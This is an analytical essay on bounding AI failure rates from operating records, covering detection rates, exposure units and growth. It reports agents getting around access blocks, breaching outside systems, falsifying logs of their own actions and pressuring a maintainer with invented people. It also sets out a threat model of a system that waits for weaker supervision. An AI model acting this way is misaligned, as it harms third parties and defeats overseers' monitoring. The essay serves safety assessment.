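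A single value of d can also be misleading when there are several kinds of failure. A company might notice 99% of the times its agent crashes a customer's system but only 1% of the times the agent reads a file it shouldn't. The average detection rate depends on how common each kind is, which is what the assessor is trying to find out. If both kinds count as failures, she has to use the lower figure, and the bound is 300/n.

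### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others.

The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. It also had hardware interlocks, independent safety devices that limited the consequences of the error. If "failure" means an overdose, the interlocks prevented failures, but if it means a dangerous software error, they made failures very hard to notice, so d was close to zero. The Therac-20's record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software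 is safe because of its extensive use, since safety is a property of the whole system.

Even overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could go unrecognised. In December 1985, a woman treated with it in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening of the skin, and the hospital continued her treatment. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned there, or in an earlier case at Kennestone, until people understood the later accidents. Anyone counting failures before then would have missed both.

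The manufacturer, AECL, later commissioned a safety analysis that gave every kind of software error a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and justified the figure by the software's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to giving every type of car failure the same rate. Under the rule of three, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which a small fleet of machines could plausibly accumulate. But those hours would be evidence for the rate only if staff had recognised failures when they happened, and staff at Yakima had not.

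### AI failures discovered months later

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine accessed files without permission on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The system had blocked its requests for certain information, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached internal file names and aggregate health statistics, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

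OpenAI discovered its agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays this from OpenAI's account. The Australian government learned of the access only when OpenAI sent an email on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

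Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Both companies' systems had already failed by 1 July, but an assessor who gathered their public incident reports that day would have found neither these breaches nor the Medicare access, and so would have counted no failures of this kind.

A delay in discovering failures has the same effect as a low d for recent exposure. If failures take two months to discover, the last two months of a record add almost nothing to the evidence, however much the system ran in that time. This matters most when use is growing quickly. If use doubles every two months, half of the exposure lies in the last two months, and the assessor should double the bound. She can avoid the problem by stating the bound only for the period that investigators have had time to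 examine.

The size of a failure also affects d. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, two days after the attack got going. If people have only a 1% chance of noticing each participant, they have a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one of 700. Clustering therefore reduces the number of trials a record is worth but makes failures easier to detect, so an assessor who corrects for both shouldn't simply multiply the two corrections. But if a blind spot hides every participant in the same way, a batch of 700 is as hard to detect as a single failure.

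### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

A log can also record a failure but not its type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows or blocks each manoeuvre the car plans. It can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous one (a false negative). In their model, the assessor knows how many failures there were but may not know their types. This problem is narrower than that of unnoticed failures, since they assume the count is right.

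The analysis uses the same conservative method. Before seeing the record, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most 1.09 wrong decisions in ten billion. She then wants 95% confidence in a looser limit. As long as there are no failures, she needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log would have recorded that kind of failure.

The results diverge after one failure. Suppose the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure needs roughly another 10¹⁰ clean decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who takes the kind into account, and believes that each kind has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, needs about 10¹³, a thousand times as many. If she sets a minimum probability only for the two kinds combined, her confidence drops to zero and never recovers.

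The last result arises because her evidence doesn't exclude the extreme belief that a good monitor never makes one of the two kinds of error. Under that belief, a single error of that kind shows that the monitor isn't good. Few assessors would hold this belief, so the infinite figure is more a warning about loosely stated priors than a forecast. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative, and 10¹³ decisions is a worst case. More practically, they find that an assessor can use a cautious method and still be overconfident because the log lacks detail. They recommend calculating confidence for every possible mix of failures and keeping the lowest value. With two failures of unknown kind, this means trying two false positives, two false negatives and one of each.

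Salako and Muhammad's account of how to label the monitor's decisions bears on d. Later sensor data can show whether a manoeuvre was safe if the monitor allowed it, but if the monitor blocked it, nobody sees what would have happened. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the missing outcome by simulation from the logs, so the label depends on the quality of the simulation. Salako and Muhammad leave labelling errors out of their model, so their results don't account for the possibility that a monitor with an apparently clean record failed in ways the labelling couldn't detect.

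### Measuring detection, and what it costs

An assessor can still measure d by planting known failures and counting how many the monitoring catches. For an AI agent, she might mix staged logs of misconduct with the real ones without telling the reviewers. If they catch all 29 of 29 planted failures, she can conclude with 95% confidence that d is above 90%. Showing with the same confidence that d is above 99% takes 299 planted failures with none missed.

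If 24 of 30 planted failures are detected, the observed detection rate is 80%, but the 95% lower limit on the detection probability d is about 64%. Using that limit raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n. Because both limits could be wrong, the combined claim has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. The increase in the bound is modest for a record of millions of trials, and a planted-failure test usually takes far less effort than collecting the extra trials.

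Planted failures are hard to make realistic. Testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and reviewers may be good at catching exactly those. The result applies to real failures only if they are about as easy to notice as the planted ones. This condition resembles the requirement that tests match the operating profile, but it is harder to check because nobody has a sample of the failures that have always gone unnoticed.

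The alternative is to audit a random sample of the record much more thoroughly than the routine monitoring does. When failures are rare, this usually can't measure d, because the sample is unlikely to contain a failure to compare with the monitor's results. If one run in a million contains a failure, an audit of 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of including one. But if a reliable audit of s runs finds no failure, it gives an upper bound of 3/s on the failure rate, even if the routine monitoring detects nothing. If d is known for the remaining runs, the whole record is equivalent to s + d(n − s) trials.

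Thorough audits of AI systems are expensive. For the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, three investigators worked at OpenAI on six days and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, so computing alone cost about $300 per transcript. The figure is high partly because the transcripts were extremely long and the investigators also analysed the message board. But at a similar price, auditing 10,000 runs would cost about $3 million and give an upper bound on the failure rate of only 3 in 10,000.

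Even this audit had a d below 1. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. One search found 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The search missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one involving the agent that had set up the message board.

The falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scoring rather than people. They couldn't rule out larger falsifications they had missed. If a system can alter its own logs, d may be lowest for the most serious failures, and planting failures in unaltered logs will not measure it.

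## What to count as exposure for AI systems

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was operating nearby but didn't engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces this to a timing error in the battery's computer. The computer counted tenths of a second from start-up and lost a little precision when it converted the count for its tracking calculation. The loss grew with the count, so the radar looked further and further from where the missile would be.

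| Hours since start-up | Timing error (seconds) | Distance off target (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Once a battery had been running for about 20 hours, a Scud would fall outside the area its radar was searching. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Suppose the army had recorded 10,000 runs of five hours each without a tracking failure. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 6 per 100,000 hours, and at that rate the chance of a failure in 100 hours would be 0.6%. In fact, a battery that had run for 100 hours couldn't track a Scud. Total hours was the wrong unit of exposure because all 50,000 hours came from the first five hours of a run.

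A better unit of exposure was a run of limited length. Restarting the computer set its clock back to zero, so a record of five-hour runs would have been good evidence for a battery that restarted every five hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the search area shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Army officials assumed that other users didn't run their batteries that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

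### What makes a good unit

The most basic requirement for an exposure unit is that the chance of failure be about the same in each one, which wasn't true of the Patriot's hours. Units should also be close to independent, because agents that share a situation can provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent trials. The units must be countable, and they must match the claim. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent handle payments needs to know the risk per payment or per year of its own use, rather than per word of output.

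Choosing a smaller unit doesn't create evidence. A billion clean conversations of 1,000 words each give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per conversation or 3 × 10⁻¹² per word. The second figure is a thousand times smaller, but both give the same bound for the next conversation of 1,000 words.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give an example of a count that doesn't match the claim people make from it. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automation stopped driving. Disengagements per mile are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because each chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A low rate could mean a good car or easy roads. The state describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons.

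### Seven candidates

For AI systems there is no obvious equivalent of the mile. The table compares seven possible units.

| Unit | A failure it suits | A failure it misrepresents | Is the count public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | A hardware fault that garbles output | Dangerous advice, which is one decision spread over many tokens | Companies occasionally announce totals |
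| Conversation | A harmful answer to a single question | Harm that builds up over thousands of messages | Rarely |
| Tool call or other action | One destructive command | Harm from several steps that each look innocent | Some analyses, but no regular totals |
| Agent-hour | An outside attack that could come at any time | An agent losing its instructions during a long run | Apparently not |
| Task, graded by length | Overstepping permissions after many failed attempts | The difference between hard tasks and impossible ones | For test suites, but not for everyday use |
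| Opportunity | Deliberate theft or sabotage | Ordinary factual mistakes | Apparently not |
| Model version | A flaw that training puts into every copy | Occasional errors by a generally sound model | Yes, but the numbers are tiny |

Tokens are the easiest unit of exposure to count and usually the worst choice. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one answer per million. If its developer makes the answers five times as long and the failure rate per answer stays the same, the failure rate per token falls to a fifth, but users are no safer.

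Conversations are closer to what people care about, but they vary widely in length. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) discusses news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. It also notes that models differ in how much their behaviour deteriorates over a long conversation. A record of mostly five-message conversations is therefore weak evidence about failures in long ones, just as the Patriot's short runs were weak evidence about failures in long runs.

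A tool call is a single request that an agent makes to another program, for example to run a command or send an email. Anthropic studied its customers' agents by tool call because this unit worked across thousands of customers without guesses about how each had built its agent. But Anthropic couldn't reconstruct how the calls fitted together. An agent can cause a serious breach through three calls that are each ordinary: copying a customer list into a folder, making the folder public and posting a link to it. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own programming agent, and has published an analysis of about 400,000 of them from October 2025 to April 2026.

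Agent-hours are a good measure of exposure to dangers that arrive from outside at a steady rate, such as malicious emails reaching an agent that monitors an inbox. They are a poor measure for failures that depend on how long the agent has been running. When an agent on a long job runs out of working memory, the software around it replaces its history with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in simulated workplaces broke the limits on what they were allowed to do in 87% of runs when the summary omitted those limits, and in none when it kept them. An agent that finishes in ten minutes may never reach its first summary, in which case a million such runs would provide no evidence about this failure.

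The published time figures don't measure agent-hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which counts people's time. Someone who runs five agents side by side accumulates five agent-hours in each hour.

Whole tasks have a similar problem, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a task as a series of attempts. At each one, the agent may finish the job, stop safely, overstep its limits or carry on. If e is the chance of overstepping at each attempt, and h is the chance that the task ends there in any of the three ways, the chance of overstepping within K attempts is

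(e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

With e = 0.001 and h = 0.01, the chance is about 1% for 10 attempts, 6% for 100, and never more than 10%. But if the agent can't finish and never gives up, h equals e and the chance approaches 100% as attempts increase. A failure rate per task therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

Grading tasks by length, such as the time a skilled person would need, partly corrects for this. But it doesn't separate difficult tasks from impossible ones, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In the evaluation that led to the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one, so an average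 over both kinds of task would not describe either accurately.

Model versions are the right unit of exposure for a flaw that training may or may not produce. If every copy of a model has the flaw, running a million copies is still one trial of the training process. Twenty versions without the flaw would give an upper bound of 14% on the chance that the next version has it, even if the versions were independent, which they usually aren't because developers reuse data and methods.

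Researchers haven't settled on a unit either. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agents and found 17 definitions of an attempt, ranging from a tool call to a minute of clock time. Analysts therefore can't simply pool failure rates from different evaluations.

### Counting from public data

Outsiders usually have to start from news reports of failures. A rise in reports can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by defining exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and estimating it independently of the harm. For each question, they specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period.

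Their main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a failure if the AI system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes the number of these conversations or the number of failures, so they start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They assume that the same share applies to other chatbots.

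| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of badly handled conversations rose by two-thirds while the risk in each relevant conversation fell by almost half. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025, and did not reflect the fall in risk per conversation.

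The estimates are rough. The shares handled badly come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate the problem in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. But the chosen denominator is clearly better than the obvious alternative of all users, which would have made the rate look more than 600 times lower because almost none of them raised the subject.

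The method works less well when people cause the harm on purpose. For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies, exposure means the number of attempted attacks, and nobody counts the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give a trend.

Other proposals have the same difficulty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses miles driven for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes it falls back on GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects. It adds up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halves the weight of each star every two years. A star shows that somebody liked a project but gives little idea of how many fake videos people made with it.

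*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of incidents involving AI agents, including 380 in which the agent itself acted. The records are useful for learning how agents fail, but they don't give a failure rate without a count of how much agents ran. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that use is rising substantially faster. That comparison rests on three yearly data points, and the incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and lawsuits. Even if the trend is real, it mostly reflects common incidents, so it is weak evidence about catastrophic ones.

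### A billion conversations and 10,000 opportunities

Suppose a chatbot has had a billion conversations without doing serious harm, but only 10,000 of them gave it both the means and a reason to do such harm. The rest couldn't have contained the failure, so they don't count as exposure. The record therefore contains 10,000 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per opportunity. Counting all billion conversations would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per conversation.

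The two bounds agree as long as opportunities stay equally common. One conversation in 100,000 offers an opportunity, so the bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per opportunity equals 3 × 10⁻⁹ per conversation. Suppose the company then connects the chatbot to its users' email and bank accounts, and one conversation in 100 offers an opportunity. The bound per conversation rises a thousandfold, to 3 × 10⁻⁶, even though the model is the same. It now allows an average of 3,000 failures in the next billion conversations, up from three. This still assumes that the chatbot behaves with access to bank accounts as it did in the earlier opportunities, which may have been quite different.

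Ying and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difference between runs and opportunities. They gave agents ordinary work, such as sorting email or moving data, and varied whether a forbidden action was available. No agent broke its limits when the action was unavailable, which is true almost by definition. When it was available, agents broke their limits in 55% of runs if their summary omitted those limits and, according to Bouke's breakdown of the results, in 9% if the limits were still in view. Including runs in which the action was unavailable would make all these agents look safer. The gap between 9% and 55% also shows that some opportunities are riskier than others, so an assessor may need to count several kinds separately.

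Counting exposures requires knowing what the agent encountered. A run in which the agent never opened a malicious email does not test whether it would obey one. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) logged whether each piece of planted text reached the agent. They planted up to four hazards around each task, such as a misleading message or a failed payment, and left the task unchanged. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards were present.

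Overcounting opportunities is worse than undercounting them. If an assessor counts 10,000 opportunities and only 1,000 were real, the correct bound is 3 × 10⁻³, ten times higher than the one she reports. If she misses some real opportunities, her bound is merely too cautious, provided that she also checked those conversations for failures. It is therefore safer to count only clear cases. Whether an agent had the means to cause harm is fairly easy to establish from a list of its permissions, but whether it had a reason to do so is much harder to recognise from outside.

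An opportunity can also pass without a failure because a barrier stopped the agent. Bouke divides the chance of overstepping into the chance that the agent tries and the chance that its attempt succeeds. In one study he cites, agents attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so barriers stopped them in about half of the runs where they tried. A record without failures behind a strong barrier may therefore be weak evidence of what the agent would do for a customer with a weaker one. Data on blocked attempts would provide better evidence, but only 11 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit fully distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones. The two chances aren't fully independent, since an agent may change what it tries after running into a barrier.

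### A system that chooses its moment

An opportunity, as an outside observer counts it, may not be one in the system's own judgement. This is the basis of a more fundamental objection to using operating records for advanced AI. It has five premises:

1. The system has an aim that some harmful act would serve.
2. It can judge accurately whether the act would succeed, which includes not being caught or stopped.
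3. It acts only when it judges that it would succeed.
4. Throughout the period on record, it judged that it wouldn't.
5. Later, with wider permissions or weaker supervision, it will judge that it would.

If the first four premises hold, the record will be clean however long it is, just as it would be for a harmless system. An assessor who initially thought a harmless system 99 times as likely as a waiting one should therefore still think so after a billion clean conversations. The fifth premise means the failures come later. Because the system's chance of acting jumps when its judgement changes, it has no constant failure rate per token, per hour or per outwardly similar opportunity, and its past trials are not a sample of its future ones.

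The leap-day bug's trigger was also missing from the record, but a tester who thinks of 29 February can include it, because the date arrives whether or not anyone is testing. Here, the supervision that makes the record reliable also keeps the trigger out of it.

The argument works only if the system's judgement is extremely good. Suppose the system wrongly expects to succeed in a fraction m of its opportunities, and people notice each time it acts on that mistake. The chance of a clean record over n opportunities is then (1 − m)ⁿ, so the rule of three applies to m. With 95% confidence, a clean record over 10,000 opportunities rules out a system that misjudges more than 3 in 10,000. Long clean records are therefore evidence against schemers with poor judgement, but they don't rule out one with very good judgement or one whose successful acts nobody noticed.

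Current agents often look clumsy. In the study with the 82% and 41% figures, they failed in about half of the runs in which they tried something forbidden. In another study that Bouke cites, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left their plans and reasoning in writing. A system that acts only when sure of success wouldn't behave this way. But most of this evidence concerns fairly minor violations in tests, and a record of failed attempts can't include attempts that a more careful system decided against.

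Ying and colleagues' results also suggest that the agents overstepped because limits were missing from their instructions, rather than because of hidden aims. In ten further kinds of work, restoring those limits reduced violations from 62% to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available. However, the agents always had a permitted way to finish the job, so they had little to gain by breaking the limits, and the experiment doesn't show what they would do if they had more to gain.

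There is already evidence that agents' behaviour depends on what they believe about their situation. Bouke describes three incidents in which Google's Gemini broke into outside systems during testing and stopped each time it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model gave up an attack after realising that the computer it had broken into was not part of its exercise. These agents misjudged the situation at first but behaved better once they understood it was real, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Still, if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test, a record of tests is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, whether it behaves better or worse in tests.

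Testers can respond by staging opportunities in which success looks certain. These trials count as exposure only if the system can't tell them from real opportunities. In the incidents above, models mistook real targets for test targets. That doesn't show they would mistake test targets for real ones, and a more capable model may make neither mistake.

Researchers can also test the premises about the model's aims and judgement without waiting for it to act, by looking for evidence inside it. They can read the reasoning it writes before acting, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack, or train a simple classifier to recognise patterns in its internal activity that accompany deception. Finding a plan to wait by either method would be far more informative than another million clean conversations.

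Finding no deception is harder to interpret. A model's written reasoning may omit some of what affects its decision, and researchers have to train the classifier on examples of deception that they have staged or already caught. The classifier's accuracy on those examples may not carry over to a model that consistently hides its deception. Unless somebody knows how often the classifier would detect such a model, the lack of detections puts no bound on the risk, just as a lack of recorded failures puts no bound on the failure rate when nobody knows how many failures go unnoticed.

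## The bounds an AI record supports

An AI product's record can give a good estimate of how often it produces abusive replies but almost no evidence about its risk of catastrophe, so a developer who cites a good safety record has to say which harm it concerns. Abusive or sexual replies are common enough for their rate to be measured. Agents have taken unauthorised actions several times in 2026, mostly in tests. Nobody has recorded a large-scale catastrophe caused by an AI system, so for that harm the record consists only of exposure, meaning the amount of use so far.

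### Common harms

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's measurements of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, the researchers sampled about 700,000 responses from the second and third weeks after release, and another model graded each one. The table compares some of the results with GPT-5.4's scores on "Challenging Prompts", a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models).

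| Kind of reply | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% |

Even self-harm, the rarest harm in the table, accounts for about 26 cases in the sample. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, which is precise enough to be useful.

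OpenAI builds the system-card test from prompts that earlier models mishandled, so the scores don't measure failure rates in use. The share of harassment failures is over 300 times higher on the test than in use. A score of zero failures can instead understate the rate in use. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it failed about 80 times in the sample of ordinary use. These results don't conflict, because a clean result on a few hundred prompts would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1%.

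The sample behind the rates in use leaves out business customers, programming agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For the typical category, the rates also varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product.

OpenAI also tried to predict these rates before release. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and then measured 35.2, a 21-fold error that they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They could detect the error because the sample contained about 250 cases. If they had predicted one case in ten million and the true rate had again been 21 times higher, the same sample would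 have had a 23% chance of containing no cases.

### OpenAI's claim about new misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that "No novel misaligned behavior occurs in ChatGPT traffic" above a threshold of about 2.9 cases per 100,000 responses. They audited the GPT-5.4 sample, found no new type of misaligned behavior, and concluded that the result was consistent with the hypothesis.

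The rule of three would have given a much lower figure, 0.43 per 100,000. The threshold is higher because the calculation assumes that the audit recognises a new type of misbehaviour only if it appears at least ten times. It also allows for up to ten unknown types, and limits the chance of missing any of them to 5%, so each type gets 0.5%. The threshold θ therefore solves

P(fewer than 10 cases in n responses) = 0.005.

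A type with 20 expected cases has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is therefore 20/n, compared with 3/n for an audit that would recognise a single case.

This careful use of an operating record supports only a modest claim. At a billion responses a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 28,600 times a day. The claim also depends on the audit never missing a type with ten cases. Williams and colleagues have limited evidence for that, because the calculator hacking their audit would have caught before release is fairly common. If the audit needed 100 cases to recognise a new type, the threshold would rise to about 18 per 100,000.

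The paper doesn't claim that its method covers catastrophes. Its example is a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which it calls "unlikely to appear" in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in that simulation would be about 10%. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

### Ten runs out of 122

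The clearest count of unauthorised actions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave seven models a computer-security challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

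Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. That average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

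The five models with clean records had only 44 runs between them. That is too few to rule out a failure rate close to the overall average, and the evidence about any one of the five is even weaker.

All of these intervals are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI counted 19 separate actions but traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. If the ten runs counted as three independent failures in 41 independent runs, the overall interval would be about 1.5% to 20%.

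More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it an estimate of the rate for ordinary customers. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse. It had also made some of the tasks harder by mistake, which led agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed without leaving the intended scope. Some agents misbehaved even with proper instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the misbehavior. The tested configurations were not on sale. Ordinary use, such as asking for help with a spreadsheet, has a very different operating profile, and the 8% figure is almost no evidence of how often the model would misbehave there.

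Accounts differ on what the agents had been told. AISI says it gave no specific instruction against using the open internet. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reports OpenAI's account that both of its model's actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. Targeting a real person would count as a failure either way, but a milder action might count only if someone had prohibited it.

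AISI also says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". This statement gives no upper bound on the failure rate without the number of comparable runs outside tests and the share of failures that someone would have noticed. AISI staff discovered the behaviour three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar cases and says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

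### Blocked actions at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development provides a record closer to everyday work. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Of its more than a billion decisions that month, about one in 47,000 was a block, or at least 21,000 in total.

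The monitor may block harmless actions and allow harmful ones, so this isn't a failure rate. If every blocked action was harmful and the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, about 215 harmful actions got through in August. If only one blocked action in a hundred was harmful, the same catch rate implies that about two got through. To estimate the failure rate, Anthropic would need to know what share of blocks were justified and what share of harmful actions the monitor misses.

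A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person. That may be a sensible way to find the worst cases, but the 50 aren't a random sample from which to estimate how many of the others were serious.

OpenAI also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour on 16 September and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. As with other incident reports, readers can't calculate a failure rate from these six without knowing how much use they came from.

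### A hypothetical month without a catastrophe

Anthropic's 30,000 agents can also illustrate the most severe class of harm. The following calculation is hypothetical and isn't a claim that Anthropic has made. Suppose 30,000 agents run continuously for 30 days without causing a catastrophe. Their exposure is

30,000 × 30 × 24 = 21.6 million agent-hours.

If the hours are independent and equally risky, the 95% upper bound is 3 / 21.6 million, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per agent-hour. At that rate, about one catastrophe in seven million hours, the same fleet would cause an average of three catastrophes in the following month, when it runs for another 21.6 million hours.

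A reader who finds three catastrophes a month absurd is relying on evidence that didn't come from the 21.6 million hours. That evidence, such as what the agents can do and how people supervise them, may be good.

At 95% confidence, the 300-to-1 ratio means that the fleet needs 25 years without a catastrophe to show that the chance of any catastrophe in the next month is at most 1%. A fleet of this size would need 3,000 years without one to show that it causes less than one catastrophe per thousand years.

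These figures are generous because they count every hour as an opportunity for catastrophe. If only one hour in 10,000 included such an opportunity, the month contained 2,160 opportunities, and the upper bound is about 1.4 catastrophes per thousand opportunities. Unnoticed failures are less of a problem for catastrophes than for smaller harms, because people would notice most catastrophes, though they might not trace one to an AI system.

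### Growth keeps the record too short

Waiting lowers the bound on future failures only if past exposure grows faster than the exposure still to come. Suppose use doubles every year. After ten years, total exposure is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 times that of the first year, and the eleventh year will add another 1,024. Next year's exposure about equals all past exposure, so the bound still allows about three failures in the coming year, whether the record covers ten years without a failure or twenty.

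More generally, if use has grown by a factor of g each year for many years, total past exposure is about 1/(g − 1) times next year's. For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, the chance of getting through next year without a failure is then about 1/g. The table shows the results after ten years without a failure.

| Growth in use | Failures that the 95% bound allows next year | Chance that next year is clean |
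|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 91% |
| 10% a year | 0.5 | 86% |
| Doubling every year | 3 | 50% |
| 14-fold every year | 39 | 7% |

Growth would have to fall to about 1% a year for a 99% chance of a clean year. With the stricter 300-to-1 ratio, it would have to stay below about a third of a percent a year.

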